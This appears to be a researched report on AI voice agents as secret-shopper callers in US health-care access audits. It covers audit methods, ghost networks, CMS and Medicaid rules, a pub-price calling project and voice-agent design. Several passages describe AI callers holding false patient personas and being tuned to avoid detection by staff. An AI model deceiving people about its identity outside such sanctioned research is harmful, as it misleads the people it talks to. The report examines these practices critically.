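# AI voice agents as secret shoppers in audits of access to health care

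## What a secret-shopper audit of access to care measures

In a secret-shopper audit of access to care, callers pose as patients, phone medical offices and ask for an appointment. These callers are known as secret shoppers, simulated patients or mystery callers. Researchers and regulators in the United States use the method to find out whether people with a given kind of insurance can in practice get care from the clinicians their insurer lists. A newer proposal is to use a synthetic caller, an AI voice agent that holds the telephone conversation in place of a person. Whether it could replace human callers depends on what they do and what their results mean, both of which vary from audit to audit.

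### Why callers pose as patients

Asking doctors' offices whether they take new patients produces unreliable answers. *Secret shopper studies* (Rankin, Mosier-Mills and colleagues, 2022), a guide to the method from a Yale group that has run more than 20 such audits, reports that offices tend to overestimate their capacity when a survey asks about hypothetical new patients. Offices may also not be fully open about how readily they take Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. In one audit that the guide cites, orthopedic surgeons' offices responded differently to a faxed survey about Medicaid than to a caller who posed as a Medicaid patient and tried to book an appointment.

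Part of the explanation is the Hawthorne effect, people's tendency to change their behavior when they know they are being observed. A revealed caller, who tells the office that the call is a survey, risks causing this change. The pretext also changes the question. A survey caller asks about policy, while a caller posing as a patient with symptoms asks for an appointment, so the receptionist has to check the calendar. Rankin and colleagues therefore advise callers to present a concrete case and not to check beforehand whether an office accepts Medicaid, because checking would bias the sample toward willing offices.

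In 1994 the Medicaid Access Study Group used secret shoppers to show that Medicaid patients had more trouble getting timely appointments, which helped explain why they went to emergency departments with non-urgent problems. Rankin and colleagues advocate secret shopping, but they concede that callers' notes are partly subjective, which is hard to control, and that researchers often struggle to make enough calls for firm statistical conclusions.

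### One audit from directory to result

*Persistence of Provider Directory Inaccuracies After the No Surprises Act* (Haeder and Zhu, 2024) describes an audit in Pennsylvania, with a round of calls that ran from June 13 to November 28, 2022. The calls covered five of the seven insurers then selling plans on the state's marketplace, the exchange set up under the Affordable Care Act where people buy individual coverage.

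The sample came from the insurers' online directories, which list the clinicians in each plan's network, meaning those who have contracted with the insurer to treat its members. Each caller received a randomly chosen "home address" in Pennsylvania and searched the directory for nearby clinicians in one of seven specialties, from primary care to neurology. The researchers distributed the addresses across the state in proportion to marketplace enrollment, so the sample approximates what a patient would find rather than an even draw from all the clinicians listed.

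Callers work from a script. The Pennsylvania callers presented themselves as consumers and asked for the next available appointment. They also checked whether the clinician worked at that number, practiced the listed specialty and belonged to the network. Rankin and colleagues recommend piloting a script on real practices, preparing standard replies to common staff questions, and then following a call tree, in which each answer determines the next question. The caller should still sound conversational and should discuss insurance only after the conversation about an appointment has begun.

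Some audits compare two groups of patients by making paired calls, which are two calls to the same office that differ in one stated feature. In their own study of urgent care centers, Rankin and colleagues randomly selected 25 centers per state. A caller described a father with a known hernia who now had symptoms of strangulation, a surgical emergency, and asked whether to bring him in. The caller said he had Blue Cross, a private insurer, in one call and Medicaid in the other, and kept every other detail the same. The guide recommends waiting at least two weeks between calls to the same practice, and trying a different weekday and hour for the second, so that the result doesn't depend on one employee's mood and nobody recognizes the story. Centralized phone lines make this harder because one operator may answer for many offices in the sample.

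In Pennsylvania, the callers ended each call as soon as they found an error in the listing, since a real consumer would have had little reason to continue. They booked no appointments. A listing with both the wrong specialty and the wrong network status could therefore be recorded as having only one error, and Haeder and Zhu acknowledge that they may have undercounted errors this way.

The caller then records the outcome under a disposition code, a category such as "appointment offered", "voicemail" or "wrong number". The researchers use these codes to calculate the offer rate, the share of audited offices that offer an appointment meeting the audit's criteria. The criteria usually include a limit on the waiting time, measured from the day of the call to the earliest appointment date offered.

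The share of listings that offer a timely appointment depends on whether unreachable listings are counted. In a hypothetical audit, callers try 100 listings. Forty are unreachable because the number is out of service or the clinician has left. Of the other 60 offices, 45 offer an appointment, 30 of them within 15 business days. The rate of offers within 15 business days is therefore 30% of all listings but 50% of reachable offices. The average wait includes only the 45 offices that offered a date, so it can look short in a region where many offices turn everyone away. None of these figures covers what happens after the offer, such as whether the visit takes place or how good the care is.

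### Ghost networks

Critics call an insurer's network a ghost network when many of the clinicians in its directory cannot be reached, are out of network or take no new patients. A patient may choose a plan for its long list of psychiatrists and find that none will see them, or may see a listed doctor and be billed at out-of-network prices.

In the best-known demonstration, staff of the US Senate Finance Committee called 120 listings for mental health care in 2023. The listings came from 12 Medicare Advantage plans in six states. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the public insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. The staff got an appointment in 18% of the calls. With 120 calls, chance alone could move that figure by about seven percentage points in either direction, which is far too little to explain such a low rate. An average of ten listings per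 plan is too few to rank one insurer against another.

Larger reviews give less dramatic figures because they measure different things. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, checked the online directories of 142 Medicare Advantage organizations between June 2022 and June 2024. *Directories on the Hook* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that CMS found at least one inaccuracy in 44.29% of 18,852 provider locations. That review covered care in general and checked whether entries were accurate. If a psychiatrist's entry is accurate but the psychiatrist has no openings, a secret shopper would count a failure and a directory check would not. In October 2025, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported on a third measure, whether listed providers had delivered services. On average, 55% of the behavioral health providers listed in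 the plan networks under study had provided no services to the plan's enrollees in 2023.

A single audit cannot show whether anyone fixes the errors. Under the No Surprises Act, in force since 2022, insurers must verify and update their directories at least every 90 days. Haeder and Zhu tested what became of the 2,134 faulty listings from the Pennsylvania audit by going back to them between December 11, 2023 and January 8, 2024, a mean of 541 days after the first contact. They completed the process for 1,802 of the listings:

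| State of the listing at follow-up | Listings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removed from the directory | 451 | 25.0% |
| Still listed, now correct | 240 | 13.3% |
| Still listed, still wrong | 726 | 40.3% |
| Still listed, office not reached | 385 | 21.4% |

Callers did not reach the offices for 385 listings, so the share of old errors that remained could be anywhere from 40%, if all those listings were correct, to 62%, if all were wrong. Of the 966 listings for which callers reached an office, three in four still had an error. The most common error was wrong contact information, and only 34 listings showed an out-of-network clinician as in network.

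Insurers differed widely in the share of faulty entries they had removed (51.3% for one, 14.6% for another), which suggests the errors are not simply an unavoidable result of keeping a large directory. Haeder and Zhu also found fewer remaining errors around Pittsburgh and Philadelphia than in the rest of Pennsylvania (36.1% versus 44.9%).

Two rounds of calls, however, cannot show when an entry was corrected. An entry that was right in December 2023 might have been fixed within a month of the first call or more than a year later, and only the earlier fix would satisfy a 90-day rule. To check compliance with such a rule, callers would have to repeat the calls at least every 90 days. Over the same 541 days, that means about six rounds, or some 12,800 calls for the original list before any second attempts. A synthetic caller looks attractive for this kind of workload.

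### The rules that create demand for calls

For most of the method's history, academics and occasionally government offices decided when to run an audit. Federal rules now require one large group of insurers to arrange regular secret-shopper calls, and will soon require states to do the same.

The first duty applies on the federally run marketplaces, and CMS's *Appointment Wait Time Secret Shopper Survey Technical Guidance* (2024) describes it in detail. Since January 1, 2025, patients must be able to get a behavioral health appointment within 10 business days and a routine primary care appointment within 15. An insurer complies if enrollees who seek an appointment can schedule one within the limit at least 90% of the time. To show compliance, each medical insurer must hire a third party to run a secret-shopper survey between January and the end of May every year. The contractor cannot be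 an affiliate of the insurer or share a parent company with it. An insurer that skips the survey or falls short of 90% must add clinicians to its network.

Callers in these surveys must pose as new patients. CMS chose this group because more than half of enrollees on the federal marketplaces join or switch plans each year and may need a doctor who has never seen them. The appointment can be in person or by telehealth, whichever is sooner. CMS also set a 30-business-day limit for non-urgent specialty care, but did not initially require surveys of specialists. The requirement still excludes them, according to *FFE Appointment Wait Time Standards*, a page by Forvis Mazars, a consulting firm that sells these surveys.

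The 90% pass mark and the 18% that the Senate staff found have different bases, so they can't be compared directly. The marketplace contractor draws its sample from a file that CMS builds from the insurer's certification data, not from the directory that consumers see. If a clinician has left the network, or the office does not respond after the permitted attempts, the contractor replaces that clinician with one from a reserve list. Many of the entries that make a network a ghost network therefore drop out of the sample, so an insurer could meet the waiting-time standard and still publish a directory full of phone numbers that don't work.

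CMS's *2027 Final Letter to Issuers in the Federally-facilitated Exchanges* (2026), issued on May 28, keeps the 2025 approach to waiting times for all insurers on these exchanges. The letter allows qualifying states to take over other reviews of whether a network is large enough, but insurers in those states must still continue the secret-shopper surveys.

Most states pay private managed care plans to cover their Medicaid members, and in 2024 CMS set national limits on how long those members may wait for care. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS unveils managed care rule, refutes nursing home rule complaints* reports that officials expected the rule to improve access for nearly three-fourths of beneficiaries. It also quotes Dan Tsai, then the federal official in charge of Medicaid, as saying that managed care had never had an actual standard of access before.

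The wait limits and pass mark for Medicaid plans resemble those for marketplace plans. *§ 438.68 Network adequacy standards*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, sets limits of 10 business days for outpatient mental health and substance use care and 15 for primary care and for obstetrics and gynecology, and again requires 90% compliance. Each state also sets a limit for at least one other service of its choice. The state, rather than the insurer, hires the caller, which must be independent of both the state Medicaid agency and the plans. A telehealth appointment counts only if the same clinician also offers in-person visits to the plan's members.

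Unlike the marketplace survey, the Medicaid rule requires a yearly check of directories as well as waiting times. Callers must check whether the clinician is in the network, whether the address and telephone number are right, and whether the office accepts new enrollees. The contractor must report each error to the state within three business days, and the state then has another three to notify the plan. This timetable suits steady calling with results coded the same day better than the academic practice of publishing a year or two later.

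None of this is in force yet. According to a table of dates from CMS, the waiting-time limits apply from a state's first contract year beginning on or after July 9, 2027, and the surveys from the first one beginning on or after July 10, 2028. Many state contract years start on January 1 or July 1, so the survey requirement would first apply to those states in 2029. Mercer's *CMS Medicaid Managed Care Final Rule*, a consultancy's summary, puts the start of the surveys between January and July 2029. The government's online text of the regulation, as updated in June 2026, shows no amendment later than May 2024, and CMS's *Medicaid and CHIP Policy Implementation Roadmap*, current as of April 2026, still gives July 2028 as the starting point.

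In February 2026, Congress passed the REAL Health Providers Act, a separate directory law for Medicare Advantage, where the Senate staff made their calls. From 2028, plans must verify most listings every 90 days and analyze a random sample of their directory each year, and from 2029 CMS will publish the resulting accuracy scores. The act does not require secret shoppers. Under the rule that CMS proposed in October 2026, as National Law Review describes it, a plan could determine about half of its score from its own records or claims. For the other half, mainly addresses and contact details, it would need to reach the clinicians' offices. CMS has yet to decide how a plan should score an office that never responds, and is taking comments until December 15, 2026.

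## Proposals and early uses of automated callers

Researchers have discussed automating secret-shopper calls more than they have tested it. In *Who's There?*, Madson, Gade and Srivastava (2025) considered the idea for user experience research, the study of how people interact with products and services. They ran no experiment but drew on earlier studies and their own experience as mystery callers. They noted that little literature tracks how AI is affecting the method.

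### A forecast of machines calling machines

Madson and colleagues expect mystery calling to rely increasingly on machines talking to each other, while the researcher supervises and edits. Text-to-speech software can voice a caller's script, and voice conversion can make a human caller sound like someone else. A research team could choose a voice by sex, accent or dialect, and could use live translation to call in languages its members don't speak well. Many of the companies being called already use recorded menus, and software that can hold a conversation is becoming cheaper.

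The choice of voice could affect the results. Madson and colleagues cite work by Wilkinson and colleagues, who had different kinds of callers ask pharmacies about emergency contraception. Staff were more likely to tell adolescent boys than adolescent girls, incorrectly, that they were too young to get it. To measure such an effect with human callers, a team has to recruit and train different people, who will also differ in manner and phrasing. With a synthetic caller, the team could in principle change the voice and keep the script fixed.

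Madson and colleagues also warn that AI tools that answer calls may become sophisticated enough to filter out mystery calls or adapt to them, which could bias the sample. Filtering would make some offices look unreachable when real patients can get through, while adapting would keep those offices in the sample but treat test callers differently from patients. The article cites no case of either. Madson and colleagues also expect that researchers will sometimes be unable to tell whether a person or a machine answered, and that machines may respond so consistently that differences in service become hard to evaluate.

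Despite their forecast, Madson and colleagues recommend that researchers make the calls themselves for now, since mystery calling costs so little. They advise researchers who use AI voices to test them before a study, because the voices may sound robotic or unlike local customers, and to acknowledge any use of AI in the final report. They also advise researchers to rely on written notes instead of audio recording, even where recording is legal. Forgoing recording would be awkward for a synthetic caller, which has to process everything the other person says.

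That reasoning suits the studies they cite, such as one in which 22 callers contacted 591 pharmacies in Mississippi. It is less convincing for the largest audits of access to care. In a secret-shopper survey published by the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, callers made 28,161 calls between March 20 and August 18, 2023, to collect data for 7,753 simulated patients, or three to four calls for each.

### The Guinness price index

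The closest large demonstration of automated calling was a survey of pub prices. Over the St. Patrick's Day weekend in March 2026, Matt Cortland, an American AI engineer based in London, used a voice agent to call more than 3,000 pubs across the island of Ireland and ask the price of a pint of Guinness. Ireland's statistics office had stopped tracking pint prices in 2011.

Tech.eu's *Meet Rachel* describes how Cortland set up the calls. He indexed more than 5,200 pubs from Google's map data and called those with a listed phone number. A commercial platform from the voice company ElevenLabs ran the conversations, and Twilio, a telephony company, connected the calls. Cortland used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to extract the prices from the transcripts. Of the pubs called, 2,052 answered and more than 1,000 gave a price. The project cost about €200 and took a lot of Cortland's time.

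These figures imply that pubs answered roughly two-thirds of the calls and that about half of the pubs that answered gave a price. Cortland got about one price for every three calls, at about 7 cents per call or 20 cents per price. These results are approximate because he gave only round minimums for the number of calls and prices.

The agent, which Cortland named Rachel, had a Northern Irish accent and used the light pretext that it was looking to come in for a drink. If staff questioned it, the agent explained that it was compiling a price comparison list, and it confirmed that it was an AI if they asked. A secret shopper in a health-care audit would normally keep up the pretext, so the agent falls somewhere between a secret shopper and a revealed caller.

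Few of the staff seemed to realize that they were talking to a machine. Angelo (2026), in *A man used AI to call 3,000 Irish bartenders*, reports that Fortune reviewed some of the transcripts and reached the same view. One pub owner in Tipperary said afterwards that he hadn't realized. However, a reader cannot tell from a transcript whether a bartender had doubts but gave the price without voicing them. As far as the published accounts show, nobody surveyed the staff afterwards, so the detection rate is unknown.

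Cortland made some of his design choices to avoid suspicion, and at least one removed a simple check for misheard numbers. In early versions, the agent repeated the price and asked whether it was right, but this made the calls longer and gave people time to become suspicious, so he cut it. The final version asked the question, thanked the person and hung up. The check matters for appointment dates too, which are at least as easy to mishear as prices.

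A bartender in Enniskillen jokingly quoted £25 before offering a pint for £5, and Tech.eu suspects that the lowest price in the index, €3 at a pub in Galway, was also a joke. Cortland describes the prices as verified, but neither Tech.eu nor Angelo mentions people checking a sample of them by phone or in person. The site lets the public correct prices, which may remove errors over time but doesn't measure how many the agent made.

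In an interview published as Twilio's *From Idea to Index*, Cortland said that phone menus were one of the biggest obstacles and that he had built different call-routing paths to get around them. One call to a venue in Lisburn reached a hotel chain's automated phone system, but the two systems failed to communicate and the agent got no price. He also found that calls went better with some background noise, because the voice could seem too perfect in a silent room. This may be a bigger problem in calls to doctors' offices, since most front desks are quieter than a busy pub.

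Cortland sent the calls in batches and adjusted the prompts between them. This is sensible for compiling a price list, but in an audit, a difference between offices called in the first week and those called in the last might come from the changed prompts. An audit team would need to finish adjusting the prompts in a pilot and then keep them the same for every call.

### Why an appointment is harder than a price

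Almost anyone in a pub can find out what a pint costs. At one pub in Cavan, the man who answered the phone worked in the kitchen, and he went behind the bar to check. The answer is a single number, and the call can end once the caller has it.

An appointment caller has to reach someone with access to the clinician's calendar. In the marketplace surveys, CMS limits contractors to 20 minutes in a phone tree and three contact attempts per clinician. The scheduler who answers may ask for a date of birth, an insurance number or a referral, offer a nurse practitioner in place of the listed doctor, or suggest another location. The caller has to give answers that fit the cover story and decide whether the offer meets the audit's criteria.

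There is also more to record. Zocdoc's *The End of Ghost Networks* (2026), a secret-shopper study by a company that sells online appointment booking, lists six items for each attempt: the phone number, whether the practice accepted new patients, the address, the specialty, whether visits were in person or by telehealth, and the time to the first appointment. Zocdoc does not describe its callers as automated. Its results help to locate the difficulty, because all 1,042 clinicians in the sample had openings for new patients that could be booked online:

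| Result of calling the same 1,042 clinicians | Number from Zocdoc's directory | Number from the federal directory |
|---|---|---|
| Office answered | 732 (70%) | 435 (42%) |
| Office offered an appointment | 695 (67%) | 401 (38%) |

More than nine in ten of the offices that answered offered an appointment, whichever directory supplied the number. Nearly all the failures came earlier, from wrong numbers, voicemail and unanswered phones. Zocdoc has a commercial interest in showing that telephones work badly, and a sample of clinicians with known openings will produce more offers than a typical insurer's directory. Even so, the pattern suggests that a synthetic caller would need to be good at both reaching the right person and talking to them. Cortland's agent had some of its worst trouble with phone menus.

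Failed calls also have different consequences in the two projects. When a pub gives no price, the index is missing a price, which does little harm unless such pubs charge differently from the others. In an access audit, a failed call can count as evidence against the insurer. Suppose 100 offices would all offer a patient an appointment, but a synthetic caller cannot get through the phone trees at 20 of them. If the audit records those 20 as unreachable, it will report an offer rate of 80% among all listings when the true rate is 100%. The disposition codes would have to distinguish failures by the caller from failures by the offices.

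### Automated calls in health care

Thaplawala and Eldekin's *The state of front desk* describes the health-care project closest to an audit. They placed 396 automated test calls to the published scheduling lines of 198 US hospitals, two to each at different times of day, to see whether a person answered. A person answered at only one in six of the hospitals, and about two-thirds of the calls reached nobody. The results were hardly better during office hours.

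The calls measured one step of access and did not request an appointment, so they don't show how often callers would be offered one. Sully.ai, the company that published the results, sells an AI receptionist and presents it as the remedy. A more basic problem is that an AI caller that can't get through a phone tree produces the same result as a hospital where nobody answers. Thaplawala and Eldekin's summary does not explain how they told these apart. A person dialing the same 198 numbers might or might not have reached someone more often.

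Two companies have used AI to ask pharmacies whether they had certain drugs in stock. Richie Cartwright's weight-loss startup, Fella, used an AI product to ask about GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes Wegovy, according to KFF Health News' *Call Centers Replaced Many Doctors' Receptionists*. The article gives no results. Infinitus, which automates telephone calls for health-care companies, published more detail in *What happens when you set hard-to-find GPUs and AI algorithms to locate*. During a national shortage, its engineers set up an AI assistant to call 4,000 US pharmacies over 24 hours about Wegovy and Saxenda, another weight-loss drug. The assistant had to get through each pharmacy's phone tree and talk to a pharmacist.

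Infinitus reported that no starter doses were available. North Dakota had the best supply of later doses, with about 25% of pharmacies reporting stock, while New York, Louisiana, Colorado and Connecticut had almost none. Infinitus did not report how many of the 4,000 pharmacies answered. If the calls had been spread evenly across the states and every pharmacy had responded, each state would have had 80 results, and chance alone could have moved the North Dakota figure by nine or ten percentage points either way. Fewer answers would increase the uncertainty. The question is also more like Cortland's than a secret shopper's, because staff can check whether a drug is in stock without knowing anything about the caller.

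Other AI agents request appointments on behalf of real patients. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, is testing AI agents that phone doctors' offices to schedule visits, according to The Spokesman-Review's *UnitedHealth's $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors* (2026). The article doesn't give the number of calls or the share that ended in a booking. HealthMine's *Increase PCP visits, improve member outcomes* advertises a similar agent to health plans. The company says the agent can navigate phone menus, wait on hold and speak with front desk staff in more than 40 languages. Hughes's *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients* (2026) reports that Zocdoc opened its service to AI agents in October 2026, so some bookings by AI may not need a phone call.

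Booking agents do much of what synthetic callers do, but without deception, because they call for real patients who want the visit. An insurer could also use their call records to learn which of its listed clinicians take new patients. Those records could not replace the required marketplace survey, because they would come from the insurer itself and would cover the clinicians members wanted to see rather than a random sample.

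Vendors also use AI calls to check directories. Sunny Health AI's *Sunny Network Integrity* describes a product that combines insurers' files, information from the web and automated calls to clinicians' offices. The company says that in pilot studies of medical and dental listings, accuracy was 90% before the calls and 100% after them. It gives no sample size and does not explain how it established the correct answers. If it treated the answers from the calls as correct, the listings would score 100% even if the agent misheard some answers or the receptionist was wrong. Offices may also give an AI that openly asks about new patients the same optimistic answers they give other survey callers.

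The table grades these uses on four points that matter to an auditor. "Not given" means that the published account contains no such information.

| Automated calls | Purpose | Disclosure of AI | Comparison with human callers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guinness index (Tech.eu) | Collect prices | If asked | Not given | Not given |
| Hospital lines (Thaplawala and Eldekin) | Measure whether a person answers | Not given | Not given | Not given |
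| Pharmacy stock (Infinitus) | Locate scarce drugs | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Pharmacy stock, Fella (KFF Health News) | Locate scarce drugs | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| UnitedHealth trial (The Spokesman-Review) | Book for real patients | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Booking agent (HealthMine) | Book for real patients | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Directory checks (Sunny Health AI) | Correct listings | Not given | Not given | Claim of 100% accuracy, no method |

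### The missing audit

As of early December 2026, searches of PubMed, preprints, news coverage and the wider web had found no peer-reviewed audit of access to health care that used synthetic callers, and no regulator's pilot of such an audit. The searches could have missed a contractor that automated its calls without announcing it.

Published work on secret shopping still describes the older methods. *Mystery Client Methodologies to Evaluate Abortion Care and Access* (2026) reviews 40 studies published between 2006 and 2025 and groups their methods into phone calls, in-person visits, and texts or online messages. Twenty of the studies used phone calls. Priority Health's *CMS secret shopper survey assessing appointment wait times launches soon* tells doctors' offices to expect unannounced calls during business hours from Press Ganey, a survey company, for the federally required marketplace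 survey.

States could try synthetic callers before the federal Medicaid requirement takes effect. Many states already use secret-shopper surveys to monitor their Medicaid plans, according to the National Health Law Program's *Best Practices for Medicaid Secret Shopper Survey Implementation*. A state could add automated calls to a random part of an existing survey and compare the results with those from its human callers.

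Research on AI voice agents in health care has mostly concerned calls to patients. *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* (Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar, 2025) discusses agents that would extend a clinical team's reach. One Medicaid plan in California has already used an agent for more than 800,000 calls to its members, according to KFF Health News' *AI Is Being Used to Boost Medicaid Enrollment, but Not Without Concerns*. *Automated Survey Collection with LLM-based Conversational Agents* (2025) proposes telephone agents built on large language models for health surveys. The polling company Gallup is also studying AI interviewers, and lists consent and disclosure among the legal questions it has to settle. Unlike an agent that conducts an open survey, a secret shopper has to maintain a false identity and persuade a busy receptionist to look for a free slot.

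Survey researchers have begun to plan a comparison of human and AI callers, which the health-care calls lack. Koca's *Validating AI Voice Agent Methodologies for Behavioral Data Collection in Kenya* describes a planned randomized study in which 800 respondents will answer questions about vaccine confidence from either a human interviewer or an AI voice agent. The study will compare errors, completeness, depth of answers and respondents' experience, and will check whether answers to individual questions differ. An equivalent access audit would randomly assign medical offices to human or AI callers using the same script, then compare how often they are offered appointments and how long they would have to wait.

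## How a synthetic caller conducts and records a call

A synthetic caller has to get through a phone tree, wait on hold, recognize when a person answers, ask for an appointment, deal with the scheduler's questions and end the call without booking. Software then reduces the conversation to a disposition code and a date. No audit by a synthetic caller is known, but most of these steps have counterparts in protocols for human secret shoppers or in the calls that AI agents already make to insurers and survey respondents.

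### The steps of one call

Before dialing, the software loads the clinician's name, specialty and phone numbers, the insurance plan, and the details of the fictitious patient. The caller ID that the office sees also matters. *Development of an unannounced standardized patient protocol* (Kelley, Smid and colleagues, 2021) describes a protocol for human callers in rural Utah who posed as a pregnant woman in treatment for opioid addiction, or as her partner. The callers used Google Voice so that the office would see a local area code.

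If a phone tree answers, the agent has to listen to the options, choose the one for new appointments and send its keypad tone. It also has to tell a recording from a person. Otherwise it talks over a recorded menu, or stays silent until a receptionist hangs up. Holds make this difficult too, because the music often alternates with recorded speech that needs no reply. AI agents already face this problem when they call insurers to check patients' drug coverage. *INSURE-Dial* (Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2026), a study of such calls, reports that waits often exceed 50 minutes.

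Once a person answers, the agent says that it is a new patient and asks for the first available appointment with the listed clinician. In the marketplace surveys, CMS also requires callers to confirm that the clinician provides primary or behavioral health care at that location and, if the clinician offers both in-person and telehealth visits, to get the first available date for each. If the clinician is not taking new patients, the caller asks when that will change and whether there is a waiting list.

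In six pilot calls for the Utah protocol, front-desk staff sometimes transferred the caller to a nurse or medical assistant before the caller could ask for an appointment. Kelley and colleagues revised the procedure after each call. An AI agent that is transferred this way has to start again with the new person while staying consistent with what it told the first.

The call must end without a booking so the audit doesn't take a slot from a real patient. CMS suggests that callers say they need to check their calendar, and advises them to make sure the office isn't holding the appointment before they hang up. A developer who adapts a commercial booking agent for an audit has to reverse its usual goal of securing a slot.

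### Two designs of voice agent

One design runs three programs in sequence. Speech recognition turns the scheduler's words into text, a large language model writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads it aloud. In *AI Telephone Surveying*, Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025) describe an interviewer built this way. They argue that it handles interruptions and corrections better than older automated surveys, which relied on interactive voice response.

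The other design uses a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in and produces audio. An early example is Moshi, a 2024 model for real-time dialogue cited in *Mic Drop or Data Flop* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers. A single model doesn't have to convert speech to text and text back to speech, so it can reply sooner. It can also use information that a transcript loses, such as hesitation or a rising tone.

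The three-part design is useful for audits because every reply exists as text before anyone hears it. Software can check the text and block a sentence that contains, for example, an invented insurance number. If the agent records a wrong date, researchers can also see whether the error came from speech recognition or the language model. With a speech-to-speech model, they would need a separate transcript to trace the error and, where consent rules allow, a recording to check the transcript against.

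In *Auto Review*, Qamar, Raghuvanshi and colleagues (2025) found that models able to process audio also performed poorly at extracting details directly from call recordings. The recordings were of 2024 calls to insurers by AI agents from Infinitus, the company that made the pharmacy calls about weight-loss drugs. Newer models may do better.

### Delay, turn-taking and interruption

Before each reply, a three-part agent has to detect that the scheduler has finished speaking, complete the transcription, write a response and begin to speak. If it waits for 0.7 seconds of silence before treating a turn as finished, and the remaining steps take another 0.8 seconds, the scheduler hears a 1.5-second gap after each turn. Adams and colleagues name such awkward pauses and turn detection as technical obstacles for medical voice agents.

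Shortening the silence threshold reduces the gap but makes the agent more likely to interrupt. A scheduler looking at a calendar might say "the first thing I have is", scroll for two seconds and then give the date. An agent with a 0.7-second threshold would start talking during the pause. The scheduler might then never give the date, or might give it while the agent is speaking, which makes it harder to transcribe.

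Agents typically rely on voice activity detection to decide when to reply, but it only detects whether someone is speaking, not whether they have finished their sentence. Adams and colleagues call current versions fragile and propose that agents also use meaning and intonation. An agent that used meaning would keep waiting after hearing "the first thing I have is".

The scheduler may also interrupt the agent. The agent then has to stop speaking and track how much of its sentence the scheduler heard. Otherwise, it may proceed as if the scheduler had heard the name of the insurance plan.

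*Automated Survey Collection with LLM-based Conversational Agents* describes a small test of a telephone agent at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Participants complained, among other things, that the agent cut them off, sometimes spoke too fast and changed its tone of voice. They had agreed to take part in a study, whereas a busy receptionist might hang up. The software would need to log who ended the call, when, and after how long a silence, to distinguish such failures from an office's refusal to help. Human callers normally record some of this already. The Utah protocol, for example, has a form for the length of the call, the time on hold and the number of holds.

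### The persona and its permitted facts

A language model can produce a plausible answer to almost any question, including one its instructions don't cover. If a scheduler asks about allergies, the model may reply "penicillin" even if the fictitious patient's profile lists no allergies. An invented symptom could lead the office to offer an urgent slot, which would make the wait for routine patients look shorter than it is. CMS does not allow scripts or patient profiles to suggest an urgent medical need. An invented insurance number may fail the office's eligibility check or belong to a real member. In paired calls, a birth date that changes from one call to the next adds a difference between the patients other than the one being tested.

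Developers can reduce the risk by giving the model a persona with a fixed list of permitted facts. They instruct it to state nothing about the patient that is not on the list, and supply a prepared reply for questions the list does not cover. Because models sometimes fail to follow instructions, a second program can compare the names, numbers, dates and symptoms in each draft reply with the list, and substitute the prepared reply if it finds a mismatch. This check also lengthens the pause.

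Human callers need similar preparation. Kelley and colleagues gave the fictitious patient a name, a birth date, Medicaid coverage, a medication list and a previous doctor. Her address was a vacant property, or she had none to give because she was staying with a friend. She had borrowed the phone, so the office could not call her back. The researchers call these prepared answers "work-arounds".

They also wrote rules for when callers should disclose each fact. If a caller mentions past drug use at the start, the researchers can't learn whether staff would have asked about it. A language model that has the whole profile may volunteer too much, so the software could withhold sensitive facts from it until the scheduler asks a relevant question. The expert who trained the Utah callers discouraged hiring actors, because an embellished performance can raise suspicion. An AI caller could also seem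 unrealistic even if it keeps to its facts.

CMS suggests answers for several requests that a fictitious patient can't meet:

- For an insurance number, the caller says the card isn't at hand, offers to bring it to the visit and asks for the soonest date anyway.
- For a Social Security number, the caller declines to give it over the phone.
- If the office can't find the caller in the insurance system, the caller claims to have just moved to the state.
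- For the name of an employer, the caller says that the insurance comes through a spouse whose new firm is "something-or-other Systems".

None of these covers a date of birth. A patient who doesn't know their own is hardly believable, so the persona needs one. CMS also lets insurers and their contractors create simulated enrollee profiles with plan identification numbers. When the office checks eligibility during the call, such a number helps only if the insurer's system recognizes it. CMS advises that any medical condition mentioned in a script should suit the caller's own sex, age and race, or those of the family member the caller claims to represent. This advice is hard to apply to software.

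### CMS's rules for attempts, holds and replacements

The newest technical guidance for the marketplace surveys dates from September 2024. In its March filing, *Essential Community Provider-Network Adequacy (ECP/NA) Data Collection to Support QHP Certification* (2026), CMS still attached a copy uploaded in December 2024 and estimated that 155 insurers run the survey. CMS's May 2026 letter to insurers refers to the same guidance, but its footnote gives the date of an earlier version, April 2024. The difference matters when configuring an agent because CMS's April version has no 20-minute limit on phone trees, no code for offices that require online scheduling and no suggested replies.

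The guidance does not mention automated callers. CMS requires a protocol that reasonably approximates a new patient's experience, and insurers must submit documents describing their survey process along with the results. A contractor that used synthetic callers could disclose this to CMS in those documents.

A synthetic caller may phone an office at most three times, between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. in the clinician's time zone. Two attempts can fall on the same day if one is in the morning and the other in the afternoon. Audits with human callers sometimes space calls more widely. In *Private Equity–Acquired Residential Treatment Facilities vs Other For-Profit Facilities*, callers also tried each facility up to three times but made follow-up calls on a different day.

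The main rules for calls that produce no appointment information are as follows:

| What happens | Code | What the caller does next |
|---|---|---|
| The number is disconnected or belongs to someone else | C | Tries another number if the insurer supplied one; otherwise replaces the clinician |
| The phone rings for 5 minutes | D | Tries again, up to three attempts in all |
| Voicemail answers during business hours, outside lunch | E | Tries again, up to three attempts in all |
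| The hold exceeds 15 minutes, or the phone tree takes 20 minutes including the hold | F | Tries again, up to three attempts in all |
| The connection is too poor to continue | G | Waits at least until the next half of the business day |
| The clinician is out of network | L | Replaces the clinician at once |
| The clinician has the wrong specialty | M | Replaces the clinician at once |
| The office requires a referral | N | Replaces the clinician at once |
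| The office schedules only after the caller leaves a voicemail with personal details | Q | Leaves no message and replaces the clinician |
| The office requires the caller to use an online scheduling tool | U | Does not open the tool and replaces the clinician |

If all three attempts end in codes such as D, E, F or G, the contractor replaces the clinician as nonresponsive. Replacements come at random from the reserve list. Researchers outside the marketplace surveys make similar exclusions. For example, *Assessment of Gynecologic Emergency Triage and Appointment Wait Times* left out offices that required a physician's referral before scheduling.

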